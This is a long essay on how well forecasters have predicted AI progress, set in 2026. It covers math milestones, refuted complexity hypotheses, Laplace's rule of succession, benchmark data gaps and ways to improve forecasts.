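| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after none of them had solved the hardest problem. It was less clear whether AI had passed the journal paper test. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the models couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that AI had passed "in spirit", because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

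Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, which is consistent with a well-calibrated forecast. Cotra, however, concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten tasks are too few to show whether her forecast was well calibrated or too slow, particularly when several of the verdicts are a matter of opinion. Progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of her forecast, while organising and video were roughly on schedule.

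Cotra had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which she notes tend to be easier for AI. No AI is known to have planned a whole wedding by itself, and she thinks she would have heard if one had.

### Predictions that came much too early

For most of AI's history, the best-known forecasting mistakes overestimated progress. In a lecture in November 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer didn't beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. By a generous standard, the theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 1965 Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still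 couldn't.

In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass "any single human by the end of 2025". The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the claims by heads of AI companies that went far beyond its panel's forecasts. On any ordinary reading, Musk was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted in February 2026 that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Musk's statement has no Brier score because he gave no probability.

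*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, also predicted faster progress than has occurred, though its error was much smaller. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same writers, estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At that rate, a development expected to take 12 months would take between 13 and 17.

### People against straight lines

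The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the 2022 tournament's participants with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the recent trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule over the 38 questions. The group median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

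The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On the AI questions, the no-change rule would have missed all four results. Extending a trend competes better with human judgement on those questions, but its accuracy depends on what is being measured.

Extrapolating from past progress has worked well so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best model scored 154 in January 2026, and the record had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 164 by mid-September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra's score that month as 166.

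AI revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, much faster than its earlier trend. Many people in the AI Digest survey assumed that it would double or triple, as it had before. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion.

A trend that looks smooth over years can also move in jumps over months. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The record stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters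 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

A straight-line forecast of scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would have been far too low. The best score rose from 5% in July 2025 to 38% in March 2026, or about 4 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 63% in September and 77% by the end of December. Manifold traders seem to have reasoned similarly, since in May they put 57% of their probability on a final score between 60% and 80%. Astra scored 97.6% in September, about 35 points above the straight-line forecast, although that forecast is based on scores from the old version of the benchmark, which had faulty problems.

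## Why do predictions that something is out of reach fail?

The straight-line forecast for FrontierMath failed because progress sped up. Other predictions of a limit have failed because somebody found a better method, the forecaster misjudged what is hard for AI, or the strongest model was still secret. These explanations are easy to overuse, since the same reasoning has led to many correct predictions.

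### Costing only the best known method

People usually estimate how long a task will take by counting the steps in the fastest method they know and dividing by the speed of the computer. Ron Rivest's 1977 estimate for the 129-digit number and Google's 2019 estimate for its sampling experiment were both made this way. The result is a time that would be enough, but readers tend to treat it as the shortest time possible. New methods can only shorten it, so the errors are all overestimates and don't cancel out over many estimates.

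A prediction may also fail because a better method is close to work already published. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains that Claude's algorithm for 3SUM modifies one that Coppersmith published in 1982, which used an identity from 1981. Both earlier papers had been available to 3SUM researchers for more than four decades.

But researchers don't always find a better method. The number field sieve has been the fastest published way to factor large numbers on a classical computer since around 1990, so an estimate from that time based on it would mostly need correcting for faster machines.

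### Treating failed searches as proof

Computer scientists had linked 3SUM to many other problems by showing that a fast method for one would give a fast method for another. One of these problems is to determine, for every link in a sparse network, whether it is part of a triangle. A fast method for this would speed up both 3SUM and the search for the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Researchers had tried and failed for decades to speed up either one, so many considered the triangle problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that "the evidence seemed good" for this view.

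The failures were less independent than they looked, because the links between problems that spread the evidence of hardness could also spread a solution. Claude's fast method for one version of the triangle problem sped up 3SUM, shortest routes and many others at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different identities, without success.

A problem's reputation for difficulty can also be partly self-fulfilling, because experts and students may spend less time on it, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American. Believing a conjecture is true can have the same effect. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says this belief probably limited progress on Erdős's unit distance problem, which needed a counterexample.

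Even so, failed searches often put a limit in nearly the right place. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions involving up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that the exponent has to grow in proportion to n. In the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic found, it grows in proportion to

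n × log log n / √(log n)

which is only slightly slower. An older hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, says that the exponent can't be as low as n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with that.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many limits derived from the false hypothesis also follow, with a tiny change, from the older one. For example, some problems on flat maps were supposed to need an exponent that grows at least as fast as n^0.5. If the older hypothesis is true, an exponent of n^0.499 is still impossible. They contrast this with a WIRED headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

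### Confusing a family with a single case

The new 3SAT algorithms also show why we may learn little about a single problem from a result about its whole family. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that refuting the hypothesis doesn't establish whether the new method is faster at any size a person could write down. If the formula above were the exact exponent, with logarithms to base 2, then for 65,536 variables log n would be 16 and the exponent would be n × 4/4 = n. The method would be no faster than trying every combination. For 2⁶⁴ variables (about 18 quintillion), the exponent would still be three quarters of n.

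People who predict a limit usually assume, mistakenly, that a particular problem must be hard because the general class of problems is hard. Nitrogenase is the clearest example. Chemists calculated the energy of the standard model of FeMoco, the enzyme's active site, even though they had no efficient method that works for all molecules.

For cases chosen at random, though, the difficulty of the family is a good guide to the difficulty of each case. The general formula for the number field sieve, for example, predicted fairly closely how much more work it would take to factor the 829-bit record number than a slightly shorter one. Encryption keys are random, but FeMoco evolved and may have features that make it easier than the hardest molecules of its size.

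### Judging difficulty for AI by difficulty for people

In July 2025 the physicist Yang-Hui He told audiences that AI was about as good at mathematics as the twelve-year-old Terence Tao, who had won his Olympiad medals by about that age. He used to joke that people should start to worry when it reached the level of the sixteen-year-old Tao. He now calls the joke outdated. It depended on the assumption that AI would improve in the same order as a gifted child. But in February 2026 leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture, and by May a model had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős.

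People find a problem hard partly because they have limited time to read and can't risk years on an approach that may lead nowhere. A model is trained on far more text than any person could read, and little is lost if its attempt fails. Sutherland expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Epoch AI had warned that some FrontierMath problems might stay beyond AI for decades, based on how hard professors found them.

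How hard a task is for people is still a useful measure of AI progress within one kind of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in 2019 AI systems could do only software tasks that take an expert a few seconds, but by early 2026 they could do 30-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. The report cautions that these tasks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Human time therefore works better for comparing two programming tasks than for comparing different kinds of work, such as proving a theorem and planning a wedding.

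### Expecting steady progress

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line even when it is exponential. Between 2010 and 2024, the computation used to train the leading AI models doubled every five to six months. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about a thousandfold in five years, and a forecast that the next five years will add only as much as the last five will be far too low.

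In mid-2021, machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest that shows how large the error can be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition math problems, to be 12.7% a year later. Many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50.3%. The forecasters also expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it reached 67.5%.

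Long-range forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have been moving earlier. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 2062, but by April 2026 it was 2032. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey of experts whose median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before. Forecasters who use their information well will still revise their forecasts, but they shouldn't have to keep revising them in the same direction.

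More computing doesn't guarantee proportionally better results, however, and exponential growth in spending has to slow eventually. People can also expect too much from rapid early progress, as Herbert Simon did in 1965 when he predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years.

### Not knowing about unreleased models

The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 came from an internal model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A reader could reasonably have concluded that the problem would stay out of reach for a while, because Noam Brown of OpenAI had written in August that Astra had failed at other major problems. OpenAI said that the effort had begun only a week before the announcement. The company also spent far more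 than an ordinary user would. Aaronson describes a system of 10,000 agents using millions of dollars' worth of computing.

Secrecy of this kind explains errors of months rather than decades. Aaronson thought the model behind OpenAI's October release might reach paying customers within a couple of months. Hidden models can't account for the 2022 forecasts about the Olympiad, or for Tao's suggestion that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. People can also cite hidden models to justify almost any claim, as the November rumours about RSA showed.

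### Leaving the rules unclear

GPT-5's solutions to ten Erdős problems in 2025 turned out to have been published already. A prediction that AI wouldn't solve such a problem that year could be judged right or wrong, depending on what "solve" meant. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson describes the same difficulty in estimating the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. To make a firm prediction, he would first have to settle what counts as a critical causal role, and he notes that it still isn't obvious whether Facebook played one in Donald Trump's election in 2016.

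Clear rules for judging predictions make errors visible but don't prevent them. The 2022 tournament had rules, deadlines and numerical forecasts, but both groups still badly underestimated AI. Rules can also be so strict that they measure the wrong thing, as with the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

### What fifty years of failure can show

Spiropulu and Neven infer from about fifty years of failed attempts that AI without a quantum computer will not find an efficient way to factor large numbers. The strength of that argument depends on what one believed before the search began, and a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace lets us calculate how much.

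Laplace treated each attempt as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, he considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1).

Count each year since RSA appeared in 1977 as one trial, which makes 49 failures. The rule gave 49 failures in a row a chance of 1/50, and it gave 59 in a row a chance of 1/60. Given the first 49, the chance of ten more is therefore

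(1/60) ÷ (1/50) = 50/60 = 83%

which leaves a 17% chance that somebody succeeds in the next ten years.

Now suppose AI raises research effort tenfold, so each year counts as ten trials. Ten years then add 100 trials. The chance that all of them fail is 50/150, or one third, so the chance of success rises to 67%.

Both calculations assume that a fast method exists, which may be false. Suppose instead that one starts with even odds. If there is no method, 49 failures are certain. If there is one, Laplace's rule gives them a chance of only 1/50. The failures therefore make "no method" 50 times as likely as "a method exists", and the chance that one exists falls from 1/2 to 1/51, or about 2%. Even with tenfold effort, the chance of finding it within ten years is

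1/51 × 2/3 = 1.3%

The history of failure is the same in each case, yet the answer ranges from 1.3% to 67%. A sceptic cannot safely rely on the 1.3% either, because it depends on the unit of time. Counting the same history in months instead of years gives 588 failures instead of 49 and lowers the answer to 0.11%.

The trouble is that Laplace's rule gives the very first trial a 50% chance of success. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, identifies this as the main problem with applying the rule to human-level AI, and prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1/X, the chance that m further trials fail after n failures becomes

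(X − 1 + n) / (X − 1 + n + m)

The table applies this to factoring. Davidson chose the range for a different problem, so the numbers only show how much the starting point matters.

| Chance of success in the first year | Next ten years, same effort | Tenfold effort | Tenfold effort, starting with even odds that no method exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 17% | 67% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 40% | 16% |
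| 1 in 300 | 3% | 22% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 4% |

In the last column, a more pessimistic estimate for the first year can lead to a higher estimate of the chance of success now. After 49 failures, someone who expected a quick discovery has to conclude that there is probably nothing to find, while someone who always expected the search to take centuries still thinks a method is about as likely to exist as before.

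Davidson similarly argues that the failure to build human-level AI by 2020 was not strong evidence that it was far away. Anyone who gave it less than about a 5% chance by 2036 therefore had to rely on other evidence or on a belief that predated AI research. Fifty years of failure to find a fast factoring method also cannot justify a confident prediction on its own. Such a prediction also requires a reason to think that no fast method exists, or that more research effort would not help.

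It also isn't clear how much extra effort AI represents, because a thousand agents trying variations of the same idea are not a thousand independent trials. The calculation leaves out progress short of success, such as the number field sieve, which was a large step forward.

### One construction is enough

A single fast algorithm is enough to refute the claim that no fast method exists, but proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, uses this difference to explain why computer scientists have found many more fast methods than proofs of hardness. He doesn't take that imbalance as evidence that most problems are easy.

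A first construction also tends to lead to others. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different fast algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* on 17 November, six weeks after the first. They used a similar approach to solve the version with five, seven or any other fixed odd number of terms faster than people had thought possible.

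Proofs that a problem is hard usually depend on an unproven assumption. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture established limits for many problems, but those limits hold only if P ≠ NP. OpenAI's October release did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, or of the much weaker statement that some problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time cannot be solved by small circuits.

As a result, the claimed limits that have been settled are a biased sample of all claimed limits. People who predicted that there is no fast classical way to factor may never be proved right, even if they are correct, while those who made the same kind of prediction about 3SUM have already been proved wrong.

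Some claims are easier to refute than to prove. One nontrivial zero off the critical line would refute the Riemann hypothesis, while a proof must cover infinitely many zeros. A prediction that AI will not do something by a certain date is easier to confirm than the hypothesis is to prove or refute, because people can check the prediction once the date has passed.

### Which predictions people remember

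Fortnow was replying to the computer scientist Emanuele Viola, who had argued that past surprises in the field made P = NP more believable. Fortnow objected that such arguments pick out a few results and ignore the great majority of theorems that came out as expected. He compared this to expecting to win the lottery because other people have won.

His objection has held up better than his supporting point that there had been no surprises of that size since the early 1990s. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 was surely such a surprise, but nobody has refuted his conclusion that P ≠ NP.

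OpenAI's October release shows how looking only at successes can make predictions of failure seem less accurate than they were. Someone who had predicted failure on each of the roughly 4,000 problems would have been correct on about 3,600, but a list of the solved problems would show only the mistakes. OpenAI also chose the problems and made just one short attempt at most of them, so even the full results are not a neutral sample.

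A fairer test uses a set of predictions recorded before the results were known. The 2022 tournament did this, and its participants underestimated AI on all four AI questions settled by mid-2025. Selection therefore can't explain the underestimates, but it does make predictions of limits look less reliable than they are.

### Aaronson's mistake

In 2009 Scott Aaronson recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already warning about the dangers of AI. Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent".

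In the late 2023 essay, Aaronson agrees that he was wrong not to take more seriously the possibility of a breakthrough within a decade or so. But even in hindsight, he doesn't know of any principle by which he should have predicted what happened. Researchers still couldn't explain deep learning well enough to say which abilities would appear at which scale. Hardly any experts had foreseen the breakthrough. Yudkowsky had apparently expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but progress came from making neural networks larger.

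Aaronson came close to a correct prediction once, in 2014, when he thought that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should make it vastly better. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason.

He now thinks his error was to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He treated "it might take thousands of years" as a reason to expect no change. If he had taken his uncertainty about the exponent literally and, for example, spread his probability evenly over 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, he would have given a 25% chance to the first decade and 50% to the first century.

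Some readers of the essay had made similar mistakes. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, commented that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning well, and that their theory suggested no method could make such progress in the foreseeable future. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote that his own forecasts had turned out worse than those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which seemed to rest on little more than extending exponential curves.

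Norvig's comment suggests that there was a usable principle, even if nobody could justify it from theory. Aaronson had a fair reason to distrust it, because Kurzweil's dates were more precise than any sound method could have supported. But a forecaster can take a trend seriously without believing the exact year extrapolated from it.

### An audit of the evidence

Even a forecaster who wants to follow a trend may not find suitable data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but audited the records instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

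A natural approach is to relate what a model can do to the computing used to train it. One common measure of ability, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task a model completes half the time. Costa found estimates of training computing for 43 systems and METR results for 26, but both for only seven. The gaps are systematic. Every model in the sample with downloadable weights had a computing estimate but no METR result, while 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026, had no computing estimate.

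Tests also change. METR revised its task set, and seven models have scores on both versions. On average, a model that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one. A forecaster who combined old and new scores without adjusting them could mistake part of that difference for faster progress. Seven models are too few to measure this difference precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a difference half as large would take about 31 models.

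The evidence is also less independent than it looks. Of the 71 substantive measurements Costa counted, 52 (73%) came from the same METR programme. If that programme's tasks suit AI unusually well, all 52 results will be too high.

These percentages don't describe the whole field, because one researcher chose the models in the sample and AI companies may have much better private data. The gaps are still a good reason to distrust a forecast that names a precise year, whether near or far. But they don't show that AI progress was an illusion, since many of the proofs and test results are easy to check directly.

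### What makes forecasts better

A simple trend is a good starting point for a forecast. It was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, and forecasters who depart from it have to explain why. The trend needs the right scale, since a straight line fitted to a quantity that doubles every six months will soon be far too low. It also needs a wide margin of error, as FrontierMath showed.

Combining several people's forecasts also helps, as it did in the tournament. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 40% and 70%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. Their average forecast, 40%, has a score of 0.36. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

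Pooling predictions can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, though, as the tournament's AI questions showed. Comparing different methods can at least reveal disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put human-level AI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts gave 2047 for machines that beat human workers at every task. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but averaging the survey answers alone would not have revealed it.

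Forecasters also improve when they score their predictions and learn from the misses. In 2022, after the first contest had gone badly, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. Grey and Segerie report that the result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU at the 66th, both close to the middle. The contest's forecasters again underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Two results from one person are only modest evidence that forecasters can correct a bias once they have measured it.

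Using AI to make the predictions has not solved the problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. The models were little better than chance at judging whether an advance was feasible. They were also overconfident and consistently expected advances to come later than they did. Giving the models more of the earlier research helped, but large errors remained.

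Forecasters should also state the conditions their predictions depend on. Costa recommends that a dated forecast specify its exact target, the test version, the model's tools and computing budget, the data that support the trend, how independent the sources are, and how the forecast will be scored. For a claimed limit, the most important condition is usually the method or assumption behind it.

Complexity theory offers the best evidence that it is worth stating the conditions a prediction depends on. Researchers had proved hundreds of theorems, perhaps thousands, showing that a problem was hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. When the hypothesis was disproved, computer scientists knew which results were affected, and within weeks Brunner and colleagues had a general way to repair many of them. An estimate such as Google's 10,000 years can be conditional too. If a company says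 that a task would take that long with a particular method and without using hard disks, its competitors know what to try next, and the statement remains true even if they find a faster way.
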